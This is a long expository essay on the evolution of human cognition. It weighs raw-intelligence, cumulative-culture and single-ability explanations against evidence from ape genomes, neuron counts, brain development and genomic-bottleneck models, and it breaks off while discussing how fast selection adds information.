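# Why humans out-plan and out-adapt other animals after so little genetic change

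## What has to be explained, and the three main explanations

Humans and chimpanzees are close genetic relatives whose lineages split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo et al., 2025). Their ways of life have little in common. Orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees live mostly in shrinking patches of rainforest, while humans now outweigh all wild mammals combined by more than seven to one, according to *What separates humans from other animals, including our closest relatives?* (The Conversation). By 5,000 years ago, people had settled almost every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands of Oceania (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, *The cultural niche*, 2011).

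Humans did this as one species, which is very unusual. To estimate how unusual, Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, used maps of where almost 6,000 species of mammals live to work out how much evolution usually goes with a given amount of spreading. Scientific American reported that a typical mammal would have needed 88 million years to reach the present human range and would have split into some 2,200 species on the way. Humans took about 300,000 years, according to ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* (2026), so they were nearly 300 times faster. Perreault credits culture, but the number measures only how fast humans spread without turning into new species. A species of brilliant inventors who worked alone might have spread just as far and as fast.

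The other contrast is in planning. People sow fields for a harvest months away and train for years for work they have not yet begun. In Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals*, the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf notes that hunters who set a trap at every escape route are preparing for several possible outcomes at once. Apes waiting for a treat to drop from a forked tube, by contrast, tended to guard only one exit. Suddendorf cautions that apes may fail such tests because they are bored or have trouble coordinating two hands. Chimpanzees in Senegal make crude spears and thrust them into tree hollows to kill bush babies, but nobody has reported seeing one practise.

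### Which human, against which ape

How big the gap looks depends a good deal on which humans are compared with other animals. It nearly disappears for infants, and even two-year-olds did no better than the apes with the forked tube. The gap is wide for adult foragers, but it includes the effects of decades of instruction and practice. *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) cites data showing that hunter-gatherer men eat more calories than they bring home until the age of 18, and that their output peaks at 32. Schooled adults also have writing and numerals, which almost none of them could have invented. Using a moon landing as the example compares the pooled work of many generations with one animal.

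The same problem arises with apes. In *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, Henrich and Tennie sort captive apes into four groups: those that people have raised and trained intensively, such as the bonobo Kanzi; those with a good deal of human contact, such as hand-reared zoo animals; those living with their own kind in decent conditions, without intensive human contact; and those damaged by isolation or trauma. On tests of learning from others, the groups generally rank in that order. Henrich and Tennie think apes living in ordinary social groups are the best guide to wild ones, since no wild chimpanzee grows up with a human tutor. That choice makes sense for reconstructing evolution, but Kanzi is a better subject for finding out what an ape brain could do with human advantages.

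The right comparison therefore depends on the question. Testing what brains can work out unaided would require a human and an ape who had both learned nothing from anyone. Testing how well they absorb culture would require a child and an ape with the same upbringing. Explaining why humans live in the Arctic requires comparing populations. Many arguments about human uniqueness switch between these comparisons without notice.

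### Learning that dies and learning that lasts

When a dog breeder keeps the most trainable pups of every litter over many generations, the breeder's choices act as an *outer optimiser*, a slow search that shapes a faster learner. The faster learner, or *inner optimiser*, is the puppy that discovers within a week that sitting earns a biscuit. In human evolution, the outer optimiser is natural selection, acting on genomes that build brains, and the inner optimiser is a brain learning during its own life.

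What an animal learns during its lifetime is normally lost when it dies. Boyd and colleagues imagine a creature that makes bows but cannot imitate. It starts with a rough design supplied by its genes and improves it through a lifetime of practice. When it dies, its offspring have to start again from the rough design.

*Social learning* offers a way round this problem. It is learning from other individuals or from what they leave behind, as when a small child learns to undo a gate latch by watching an older sister. Many animals do it, including chimpanzees. *Cumulative culture*, which is rarer, is socially learned knowledge that people improve over generations until it exceeds what any one of them could have invented. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, note that the dinner fork went through a succession of worse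 designs before reaching its familiar form.

Accumulation depends on *copying fidelity*, the chance that a skill passes intact from one individual to the next. If each handover succeeds nine times in ten, a skill has about a one-in-three chance of surviving ten handovers. If each succeeds only half the time, the chance is about one in a thousand. This is why Henrich and Tennie write that "a little imitation is the same as no imitation in many situations."

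### Raw intelligence and the cognitive niche

The most familiar explanation is that humans have bigger brains with more computing power, and so more *raw intelligence*, meaning what an individual can work out without knowledge from others.

John Tooby and Irven DeVore gave this idea its best-known form, the "cognitive niche", and Pinker has developed it. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey evolve speed, armour and poison, and predators evolve answers to them, both at the pace of natural selection. Humans can instead use the inner optimiser described above to model how things work, try out a plan of attack in imagination and adjust it the same afternoon. Their prey can respond only through the outer optimiser, which takes generations.

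Pinker gives an example from the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Hunters had smoked an armadillo's burrow and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them then knotted the end of a vine, fed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the sound of the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once.

According to Boyd and colleagues, who oppose the view, Tooby, Leda Cosmides and their collaborators hold that other animals have "dedicated intelligence", mechanisms tuned to particular problems, and that only humans have "improvisational intelligence", which can handle problems humans did not face during their evolution. Improvisational intelligence is close to *general intelligence* but not the same. Psychologists infer general intelligence from correlations among scores on many different tests, while improvisational intelligence is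 a claim about how a mind solves new problems.

Pinker argues that know-how, cooperation and language each made the other two more valuable, and he says that the Yanomamö inherited part of their skill from earlier generations. His theory still belongs with the raw intelligence explanations because he thinks individuals reason their way to good ideas. Social learning then lets many people benefit from the effort that went into each discovery.

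### Cumulative culture

Boyd and colleagues grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and causal reasoning. They deny that this is enough to explain human success, because "none of us is nearly smart enough" to learn alone what it takes to live in even one habitat. They argue that humans succeed because they learn from one another so well that small improvements accumulate.

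The kayak keel of West Greenland is an example of this process. Inuit hunters there could not aim a gun before their kayaks veered off course. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did nothing. He then fastened a half-submerged plate to the stern in imitation of a European rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but badly, and hid their crude rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. The submerged rudder steadied the kayak, and over fifty years, small changes turned it into the modern keel.

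Boyd and colleagues argue that half of all small random changes to a passable design will improve it, while large changes seldom do. If people also copy whoever hunts best, a population can arrive at tools that none of its members fully understands. Richerson and Boyd say that weak individual intelligence, pooled over many generations, outdoes any single genius. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whom many count in the same camp, stresses "shared intentionality", the human capacity to join minds to pursue a common goal.

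We can check whether anyone knows why the techniques work. Somebody should if reasoning individuals produced them, but perhaps nobody does if they accumulated blindly. Boyd and colleagues point to Fiji, where pregnant women avoid certain fish that can carry toxins. The women share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. This fits the cultural account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that nobody can now explain may still have begun with someone who noticed who fell ill.

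### One new ability

Another explanation is that one specific mental change made our other distinctive abilities possible. The boldest version is Noam Chomsky's. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), which Chomsky co-wrote, traces human syntax to a single operation called *merge*. Merge forms a set from two items, so *the* and *apples* give {the, apples}. It can then be applied to its own output, so adding *ate* gives {ate, {the, apples}}, and so on without limit. This is called recursion, and according to the paper no other species has it, including chimpanzees that have learned signs.

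Bolhuis and colleagues think merge appeared in "a single, rapid, emergent event". Their evidence is that the oldest undisputed symbolic objects are about 100,000 years old and that any healthy child can learn any language. In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) add that merge could not have evolved in stages because there is no halfway version of forming a set of two, though they agree that language as a whole took many steps. Neither argument is conclusive. Children everywhere would share the same ability if merge had evolved slowly but finished evolving before human populations spread apart. And even if merge has no simpler version in theory, the brain machinery it depends on may have evolved in steps. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* disputes the strongest version of the claim, that merge came from a single mutation.

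Suddendorf's candidate explanation is "nested scenario building", the ability to imagine situations that are not present and embed them in larger stories. He pairs it with an urge to exchange thoughts with others, because imagination is an unreliable guide to the future and it helps to ask someone who has experienced a similar situation. He should not really count as a one-ability theorist, since in Slate (2014) he called scenario building a complex faculty with many components.

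Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind propose a simpler explanation, that humans accurately remember the order of events. In *Memory for stimulus sequences* (2017), they concluded from 108 experiments that birds and non-human mammals easily confuse a red light followed by a green one with a green light followed by a red one. Their theory is that non-human animals keep only fading traces of what they have just perceived.

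Memory for order, though useful, may be rare because it greatly increases how much an animal has to learn. An animal that can perceive *n* different stimuli and attends to sequences of length *d* faces up to *n*<sup>*d*</sup> situations, and must learn what to do in each. Sequences of actions pose the same problem. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, note that with ten possible acts, finding one rewarding sequence of three by blind trial takes about 1,000 attempts, and finding a sequence of ten takes 10 billion. Remembering order would therefore benefit only a creature with a long childhood and many others to learn from. The evidence is disputed. Reindl and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, challenged the hypothesis after testing humans and chimpanzees, but *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge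 the sequence hypothesis* argues that their data support it.

### Which came first

Few researchers now accept any of these explanations on its own. Most accept *gene-culture coevolution*, in which culture changes which genes natural selection favours, and those genes in turn change what culture is possible. Dairy farming is the standard example. Where people drank milk, genes for digesting it in adulthood spread, which made dairying more worthwhile. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind themselves partly accept the cultural explanation. *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition* (Planer and Tennie, 2025) describes their theory as one in which small genetic gains in handling sequences came first, and culture then built nearly everything else, including thinking and planning skills.

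Researchers disagree about whether genes or culture led the process, and which contributes more. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, contrast Lumsden and Wilson, who held that genes keep culture "on a leash", with Boyd and Richerson, who held that culture keeps creating new conditions to which genes adapt. Waring and Wood judge that culture is probably leading, but they find strong evidence of an early genetic limit in stone tools that barely changed for nearly two million years. Cases like dairying come too late to show what started the process. Migliano and Vinicius, in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that advanced human cognition is a consequence of selection for passing on culture, whereas others have treated it as the cause.

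### A human without culture, an ape with it

Suppose a healthy person grew up without learning anything from anyone. If raw intelligence explains most of the human advantage, this person should still outwit any ape, devise traps, keep tools for later use and, given time, manage to live in an unfamiliar country. If cumulative culture explains most of it, the person should forage badly, perhaps worse than an ape, but still learn very quickly if taught.

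Chomsky and his co-authors treat merge as primarily a tool for thought and only secondarily one for communication, so their view implies that the person would think in nested structures even without words to express them. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind would expect the person to remember order well but plan very little.

The ape raised by humans is a weaker test of the explanations than one might hope, because all sides accept that humans have evolved some genetic advantage and so expect the ape to gain something and then stall. They disagree about where it would stall. On the raw-intelligence view, it should stall at problems that need reasoning about causes, however well it has been taught. Boyd and Henrich would expect it to fall short in learning from others, with a smaller gap on puzzles it tackles alone. Chomsky predicts that it will learn signs but never nest them inside one another,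 and the sequence theorists predict that it will perform routines but fail to keep the order of events straight.

Testing humans without culture would be more informative, but nobody can run that experiment. Stranded explorers arrive with language, arithmetic and a lifetime of habits, so their failure to survive shows at most that raw intelligence combined with the wrong culture is not enough. A child who grows up without human company has lost a great deal besides culture, so the child's difficulties can't be attributed to the lack of culture alone.

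## What genomes and brains show when humans and chimpanzees are compared

The usual evidence that humans have changed little genetically is that they differ from chimpanzees by about 1 percent, an estimate older than genome sequencing. In 1975, Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson compared the proteins made by 44 genes in the two species and found them more than 99 percent alike, as Khan recounts in *I wanna be like you*. Three years earlier, other researchers had paired DNA strands from the two species and measured the temperature at which the strands separated. Badly matched strands separate at lower temperatures, and from this the researchers estimated a difference of 1.76 percent.

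Geneticists compare the human and chimpanzee genomes, each about 3 billion letters long, by aligning the stretches that correspond and counting the letters that differ. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), an article on a website that defends evolutionary biology against creationists, cites two such counts, of 1.23 and 1.27 percent, or roughly 37 million letters. Two people differ at about one letter in a thousand, according to Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*, so a human and a chimpanzee differ about twelve times as much as two humans do.

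Only about half of those 37 million changes happened on the human side. As Mier, Andrade-Navarro and Morett (2025) point out in *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced when considering human population*, chimpanzees have changed about as much as humans have since their common ancestor. The amount of change therefore cannot explain why humans plan and adapt better than chimpanzees do.

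### The DNA that will not line up

The 1 percent figure covers only the corresponding stretches of the two genomes. Older ape genome sequences had gaps wherever the DNA is very repetitive, because a short fragment of a repeat could belong in many places. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo and colleagues filled most of these gaps for six ape species using machines that read much longer fragments. They assembled 215 of 290 chromosomes without a gap. When they compared the genomes, they found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome either failed to align or had no simple one-to-one match.

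The top of that range comes from comparing humans with gorillas. The human-chimpanzee figure appears in a chart in the supplement. Gutsick Gibbon, in *No, a New Paper Did NOT Discover Humans and Chimps are "Only 85% Similar"*, reads it as 12.5 or 13.3 percent, depending on which of the two genomes is the reference. Adding the single-letter mismatches brings the total to as much as 14.9 percent, which opponents of evolution publicised widely in 2025 as the end of the "1 percent myth". The biologist Jerry Coyne, in Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025), also called the 1 percent figure wrong, but added in an update that the two numbers come from two ways of counting.

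The measured difference between two genomes depends on whether we count letters or mutations. The Panda's Thumb gives the example of a 60-letter stretch in which one letter has changed and a single mutation has inserted nine more. The difference is 16.7 percent if we count letters (10 in 60) and 3.3 percent if we count mutations (2 in 60). Both figures are correct, but the number of mutations is a better guide to how much evolution has taken place, because one mutation can insert or delete thousands of letters.

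The larger figure is also much less striking when compared with differences within a species. By the same method, gorillas differ from each other by 13.8 percent, more than humans differ from chimpanzees. Yoo and colleagues warn that flaws in the gorilla assembly may have inflated that number, and that unaligned DNA includes missing data and alignment software failures as well as real differences. Chimpanzees differ from each other by 8 to 9 percent, according to readings of the chart, and humans by 3.4 percent, according to Gutsick Gibbon. In another of the team's alignments, chimpanzee DNA covered 89.35 percent of the human non-sex chromosomes, and DNA from a second human covered only 93.59 percent.

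A stronger reason not to treat unaligned DNA as a measure of biological difference is that it puts the apes in the wrong order. Orangutans split from the human line some 18 to 20 million years ago and gorillas less than 11 million years ago, yet Gutsick Gibbon's tally of all matching DNA puts orangutans at about 83 percent similar to humans and gorillas at between 73 and 81 percent. Gorillas score lower because they have accumulated more satellite DNA, short sequences repeated over and over, which makes up 13 percent of their genome and only about 5 percent of a Bornean orangutan's.

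Repeated sequences make up more than half of every ape genome, and they can change enormously without noticeably affecting the animal. Centromeres, the places where a dividing cell takes hold of its chromosomes, consist largely of such repeats. In the bonobo that Yoo and colleagues studied, about half the centromeres had repeat arrays averaging 110,000 DNA letters, while the other half averaged 3.6 million, and both kinds work. Chimpanzees, which split from bonobos less than two million years ago, have none of the short arrays.

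Some of the unaligned DNA consists of long duplicated segments that are rich in genes, and a few of the genes in such segments are found only in humans. The old estimate of a 1 percent difference left these segments out almost entirely.

### Why the number of changes is a poor guide to their effect

Most single-letter changes in DNA have no effect. Much of the genome has no known function, and even within a gene, different DNA sequences often produce the same protein. These neutral changes spread or disappear by chance, and they accumulate in any lineage regardless of how its members use their brains.

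Mier and colleagues set out to count the protein changes that are unique to humans. They began with 122,490 positions where the standard human and chimpanzee sequences have different amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They removed every position where at least one person in a database of about 140,000 carried the chimpanzee version, then every position where humans matched one of ten other primates. After they removed doubtful alignments and checked the rest against a larger database, 6,210 positions remained, in 4,475 proteins. These positions are mostly in the floppy parts of proteins, which tend to affect how a protein interacts with others, and seldom in the parts that do its chemical work. The example they examine in detail is in a protein found in the lining of the urinary tract.

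The true number is probably higher than 6,210. A single person carrying the ape version was enough to remove a position from the list, and among hundreds of thousands of people, someone will have a new mutation that happens to restore it. Moving to the larger database alone cut the list from 10,210 to 6,210. But even a list twice as long would be short. A search for biological processes shared by the best-conserved of these proteins found none, and nothing in the list points to the brain.

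In 1975, King and Wilson proposed that, because the proteins of humans and chimpanzees were so alike, "regulatory mutations account for the major biological differences" between the two species. Regulatory DNA controls when, where and how strongly a gene is active. One type, called an *enhancer*, raises a gene's output in certain cells at certain times. A change to an enhancer doesn't alter the protein itself, but the body may make more of it, make it for longer or make it somewhere new.

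A small genetic change can have a large effect in a growing embryo. The cells that form the brain multiply by dividing in two, so one extra round of division doubles their number and two extra rounds quadruple it. *Why Evolution Is True* puts the weight of an adult chimpanzee's brain at about 400 grams and an adult human's at 1,300 to 1,400, which is less than a fourfold difference. In principle, a mutation that kept these cells dividing slightly longer could account for most of that difference. Real brain growth is less regular, because cells stop dividing at different times and some die. Still, the arithmetic explains why biologists do not expect a large change in anatomy to need a large change in DNA.

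King and Wilson reached their conclusion by elimination, however, and a later finding seems to conflict with it. The Panda's Thumb cites work from 2005 showing that gene activity differs particularly little between humans and chimpanzees in the brain, where one would most expect a difference. The explanation is probably timing, since a genetic switch that is active for a few days in the womb can produce a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's with similar gene activity afterwards.

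### The regions that changed fastest

Researchers can look for such switches in places where the human lineage has picked up far more mutations than expected. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved*, searched for windows of 500 DNA letters with at least 29 changes since the common ancestor with chimpanzees. The average rate would produce about three.

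Earlier searches found 1,581 such regions using incomplete genomes and 3,268 using the complete genomes from 2025. Both relied on a single human genome, so variants found only in some people could be counted as changes shared by all humans. Luo and colleagues instead used eight human sequences to reconstruct the sequence of their common ancestor. This reduced the count to 1,596 regions, which make up 0.05 percent of the genome. The count may still be slightly too high because none of the eight sequences came from an African population, where human genetic diversity is greatest.

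The same search found 2,517 fast-changing regions in chimpanzees and 2,403 in bonobos. These counts are not quite comparable with the human one, because the team had only two sequences from each of these apes and so could remove fewer false entries. Still, they don't support the idea that human DNA went through an exceptional burst of change.

A region may change fast because natural selection favoured the changes or because its DNA mutates easily. Easy mutation produces many differences both between species and among living people. Selection spreads one version through the whole population, so there are more differences between species than we would expect from the variation among people. The 1,596 regions have high mutation rates, but they also have more fixed differences than those rates can explain. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of ancient selection on the set as a whole, though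 they expect that some individual regions changed because of mutation and luck.

To test whether any of the regions work as switches, or enhancers, the team picked eight that looked likely to be active in a developing brain, seven of them from the new list. They put each into a small ring of DNA in which an active enhancer would produce countable copies of itself, then injected the rings into the brains of mouse embryos. Two days later they isolated the cells that had taken up the DNA and counted the copies. All seven regions from the new list raised gene activity above the level produced by scrambled DNA.

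This is good evidence that human DNA in these places can act as a switch in brain cells, but it doesn't show that the human changes matter. The experiment compared the human DNA with scrambled sequence, not with the chimpanzee version of the same region, which might have worked equally well. The mice were embryos, and nobody measured their behaviour. When the team repeated the experiment in human heart cells with eight regions chosen for the heart, five were active there too, so whatever selection favoured in these regions may have had nothing to do with thinking.

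The gene *ADCYAP1* comes closest to being linked with a distinctive human ability. Yoo and colleagues found fast-changing sequence in and around it. In the part of the human motor cortex that controls speech, certain long-range neurons reduce this gene's activity, as do the corresponding neurons in songbirds, which also learn their calls. This may have helped humans gain fine control over the voice. However, the team compared the human neurons with those of macaques, marmosets and mice, but not chimpanzees, so the change might be older than the human lineage. Coyne does not take the link with speech seriously, because the gene does many other things. He recalls *FOXP2*, which was famous as "the language gene" until its supposedly rapid evolution in humans proved to be an artefact.

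### Genes that only humans have

New traits can also arise after a copying error duplicates a gene. The original can keep doing its job while the extra copy changes. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* lists *SRGAP2C*, *NOTCH2NL* and members of the *ARHGAP11* family among the human-specific genes that researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Mier and colleagues could not have found these genes because they compared only genes with exactly one counterpart in each species.

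*ARHGAP11B* is a human gene that arose as a partial copy of another gene after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues (2015) put it into the brains of mouse embryos. The cells that produce neurons multiplied more than usual, and in some of the embryos the cortex, which is smooth in a normal mouse, began to fold. In 2016 the same group traced the extra multiplication to a single change in the gene, from C to G, which makes the cell cut 55 letters out of the gene's RNA message and gives the protein a new tail. A version without that change did not have the effect. Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) then put the gene into fetuses of marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are nearly smooth, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex.

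So changing one letter out of 3 billion can alter the growth of a whole brain region, which clearly shows that small genetic changes can have large anatomical effects. We don't know what the bigger cortex would have been good for, because Heide's team ended the pregnancies before birth.

*SRGAP2C* affects the connections between neurons instead of their number. The original gene, *SRGAP2*, helps the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals to mature, and it limits how many there are. The human copy makes a shortened protein that binds to the original protein and disables it. Cécile Charrier, Franck Polleux and colleagues (2012) found that mouse neurons with the human gene grew more spines, and that the spines took longer to mature, as they do in human neurons. In a later study from Polleux's group, Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues (2021) reported that mice bred to carry the gene throughout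 the cortex had more connections between cortical areas and were better at learning to tell sensations apart.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing thinking, although it tested learning rather than the ability to solve new problems. Learning a laboratory task faster does not mean that a mouse is developing language or planning, and in humans the gene acts alongside thousands of others that the mouse lacks. But the experiment does show that a single new gene can both slow a brain's maturation and improve learning.

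### More neurons, on the usual primate plan

For most of the twentieth century, researchers ranked animals by brain size relative to body size. Humans came first, with brains more than seven times the size expected for their bodies. Dolphins scored about five, and chimpanzees, at 2.2 to 2.5, scored no higher than squirrel monkeys. The ranking depended on the assumption that a gram of brain is built in much the same way in any mammal.

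The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested that assumption with a method she could afford. According to SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved*, she hardened a brain in formaldehyde, mashed it in detergent until only the cell nuclei were intact, and stained the neurons' nuclei. Each neuron has one nucleus, so she could count the stained nuclei in a drop of the resulting liquid and calculate how many neurons the whole brain had.

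As brains get bigger, the number of neurons grows faster in primates than in rodents. A capybara's brain weighs 190 times as much as a mouse's but has only 22 times as many neurons, because larger rodents have larger neurons. A human brain also weighs 190 times as much as a marmoset's, but it has 134 times as many neurons, about 86 billion. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 35 kilograms.

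The human brain has roughly as many neurons as one would expect in any primate brain of its size. A chimpanzee's brain, which is a little under a third as heavy, should therefore have about 25 billion. The dense packing of neurons goes back more than 60 million years, to early primates, so humans share it with chimpanzees and monkeys. The human lineage added more of the same tissue. This fits well with the genetics, since a lineage that could already build brains efficiently would only need to keep building for longer. Robert Barton, an anthropologist at Durham University, accepts that primate neurons are densely packed but wants more data before he believes that primates gain neurons faster than other mammals as their brains grow. Herculano-Houzel had counted neurons in about a dozen of the several hundred primate species.

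Her colleague Jon Kaas thinks the primate plan also changes how a brain works. In most mammals, a larger brain needs longer and thicker wiring, which crowds out the cells that process information. The agouti, a large rodent, has eight times as many cortical neurons as a mouse and 77 times as much of the white matter that connects them. A capuchin monkey also has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white matter. Primates seem to limit the growth of white matter by keeping most connections local, which divides the cortex into more specialised areas, from around 100 in a galago to 270 in a macaque and 360 in a human.

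The best anatomical support for the raw-intelligence view is that humans have three or four times as much brain tissue for thinking as chimpanzees, and there is some evidence that the amount matters. Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species, for example by seeing whether an animal would reach around a transparent barrier to get food. Absolute brain size predicted the scores best, while brain size relative to the body predicted them poorly. Herculano-Houzel later found that the number of neurons in the cortex predicted the scores about as well as absolute brain size, and also explained why some birds with small, densely packed brains beat primates with brains five times larger. She concludes that the number of cortical neurons is the most important limit on an animal's mental abilities.

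That conclusion does not automatically apply to humans. Chimpanzees and gorillas had the top scores on MacLean's test, so it measures something that apes already do well, and restraint in front of a barrier is very different from designing a trap. More neurons would also help an animal that invents little but memorises a great deal of what others teach it, so a neuron count cannot be used to determine whether a brain grew for reasoning or for storage. Nor can it be used to test the idea of one new ability, because the detergent used in counting dissolves the brain's wiring, which would include any new circuit for, say, Chomsky's merge.

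### A brain that takes decades to finish

Human brains also grow on a different timetable. A newborn chimpanzee's brain is already about 40 percent of its adult size, while a newborn human's is about 30 percent, so more of the growth takes place after birth, when the child can see, hear and touch things. The connections between neurons take even longer to mature. Daniel Miller, Chet Sherwood and colleagues (2012) measured myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals between neurons, in the cortex of both species at different ages. It reached adult levels at around sexual maturity in chimpanzees but kept increasing well beyond adolescence in humans.

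This slow development takes a lot of energy. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) estimated that at about the age of five, a child's brain uses about two-thirds of the body's resting energy, and that the body grows most slowly at the age when the brain uses the most. Other people have to provide much of the child's food, and the calorie figures for hunter-gatherer men suggest that they do so for many years. Natural selection probably would not have kept this arrangement unless the child gained something valuable from it, and the obvious candidate is what the child learns.

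Slow growth gives experience more time to shape the brain. To test whether experience has more effect in humans, Aida Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2015) compared brain scans of 206 chimpanzees and 218 humans whose family relationships they knew. If genes control a feature tightly, close relatives should resemble each other in it much more than strangers do. Brain size followed this pattern in both species. The layout of the folds on the surface of the cortex followed it in chimpanzees, but human relatives resembled each other much less. The difference was especially large in the association areas, which combine information from the senses and take part in planning and language. The team concluded that genes control the size of the human brain fairly tightly, but that the environment has more influence on its detailed form.

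The lower heritability of the folds in human brains has another possible explanation. Heritability is the share of the variation among individuals that is associated with their genetic differences, so it depends on how varied their surroundings are. The chimpanzees lived in research centres, where the animals lead similar lives. If the humans had led more varied lives, their brains would look less heritable even if they were no more easily shaped by experience. The position of a fold is also only a rough guide to the circuits beneath it. But brain size was strongly heritable in the same people, and it is hard to see why varied surroundings would have affected the folds but not brain size, unless the folds really are more open to influence.

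Together with the mice that matured late and learned well, these findings favour the view that evolution mainly equipped humans to learn. They place the genetic change where this view predicts it. Natural selection, the outer optimiser, seems to have built an inner optimiser, a brain that experience can keep shaping for two decades or more. If evolution had instead given humans a large stock of inborn knowledge, we would expect the brain to mature early.

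We cannot tell from brain scans whether children are learning what others know or working things out for themselves. Boyd and his colleagues would say that a long, pliable childhood is useful because there are skilled adults to copy. But a child who spent those years alone, digging, throwing and taking things apart, would also benefit from a brain that experience can shape, which fits the raw-intelligence view.

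## How much information genes, lifetimes and cultures can carry

If evolution gave humans a brain that keeps learning for two decades, we can use information theory to compare how much a person has to learn with how much the genes could have supplied, measuring both in bits. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each letter of DNA is one of four, so identifying it takes two such questions. The human genome's 3 billion letters can therefore hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, slightly more than a compact disc holds.

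In practice the genome holds much less. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) cites evidence that natural selection detectably constrains less than 15 percent of the genome. Even in that part, several different sequences would often work equally well, so a letter carries less than its full two bits.

### A genome much smaller than its brain

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared this limit with the number of bits needed to list the brain's connections. He assumed about 100 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, which makes 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection means picking it out of 100 billion, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits. The full list takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome could hold.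 Zador rounds the shortfall up to "at least six orders of magnitude", or a million. By either figure, the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. He calls this the *genomic bottleneck*.

The genomes of very small animals have room to specify all of their wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a complete table of the connections between them would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome has room for about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have nearly identical wiring.

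A human genome has to contain rules instead. Zador's simplest example is a rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which can produce a grid of any size. Real rules are more complex. Growing nerve fibres find their partners by the molecules on the surface of other cells, and the same small circuit can repeat across the brain. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). Because a neuron's type determines its connections, a change to one gene can alter the same connection in thousands of places.

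Zador concluded that most animal behaviour is innate, despite the limits on what genes can specify. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. The rule for digging can be short even if the circuit that carries it out is large.

The bottleneck also applies to apes. A chimpanzee's genome is about the same size as ours, and by Zador's arithmetic, specifying the connections among its 25 billion neurons would take well over 100,000 times more information than the genome could hold. So the bottleneck explains why any mammal's genes must work through rules, but it can't explain why humans and chimpanzees turned out so differently.

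### Building a network from a short set of rules

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can produce a circuit that works without training. They used artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of simple units joined by adjustable connections. One network had about 600,000 connections and had to recognise handwritten digits. Such a network normally starts with random connections and gets 10 percent of digits right, which rises to about 98 percent after training.

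The team then used a second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to stand in for the genome. Given the labels of any two units in the large network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The large network trained on digits for a while, then the small one learned to approximate the resulting connections. This approximation became the large network's starting point for the next round.

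A large network built from the small one recognised 94 percent of unfamiliar digits before any training. When the "genome" was more than a thousand times smaller than the wiring, accuracy was still 79 percent. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, a network built from rules 92 times smaller than itself scored 76 percent untrained, compared with 89 percent for an ordinary network after full training.

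The rules helped much less with learning. On the photographs, networks built from rules started ahead but then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same score. A network wired for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a randomly wired one, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Wiring learned from photographs helped somewhat with house numbers, but only when the team carried over the earliest layers and left the rest random.

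This is a little disappointing as an explanation of humans, whose genes seem to have changed in ways that favour learning. But the team rewarded only good performance at the start, and natural selection may well have rewarded fast learning too. The method is also only a loose model of evolution, because the computer calculates which adjustments will reduce the errors, and selection can't do that.

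A later model is closer to what happened to the human brain, which grew mainly by adding more of the same tissue. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to keep track of longer and longer strings of digits, adding another copy of the same module each time the string grew. When they trained each link between modules separately, every new module added thousands of numbers to adjust. When a small generator network produced the links, the count of adjustable numbers stayed nearly constant as modules were added, which suggests that a larger brain need not require a longer genome.

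### How fast selection adds information

The information in a genome is limited both by the genome's capacity and by how much selection can add in a given time. The second limit matters for humans because their lineage split from the chimpanzees' only about 240,000 generations ago, assuming 6 million years and 25 years per generation.

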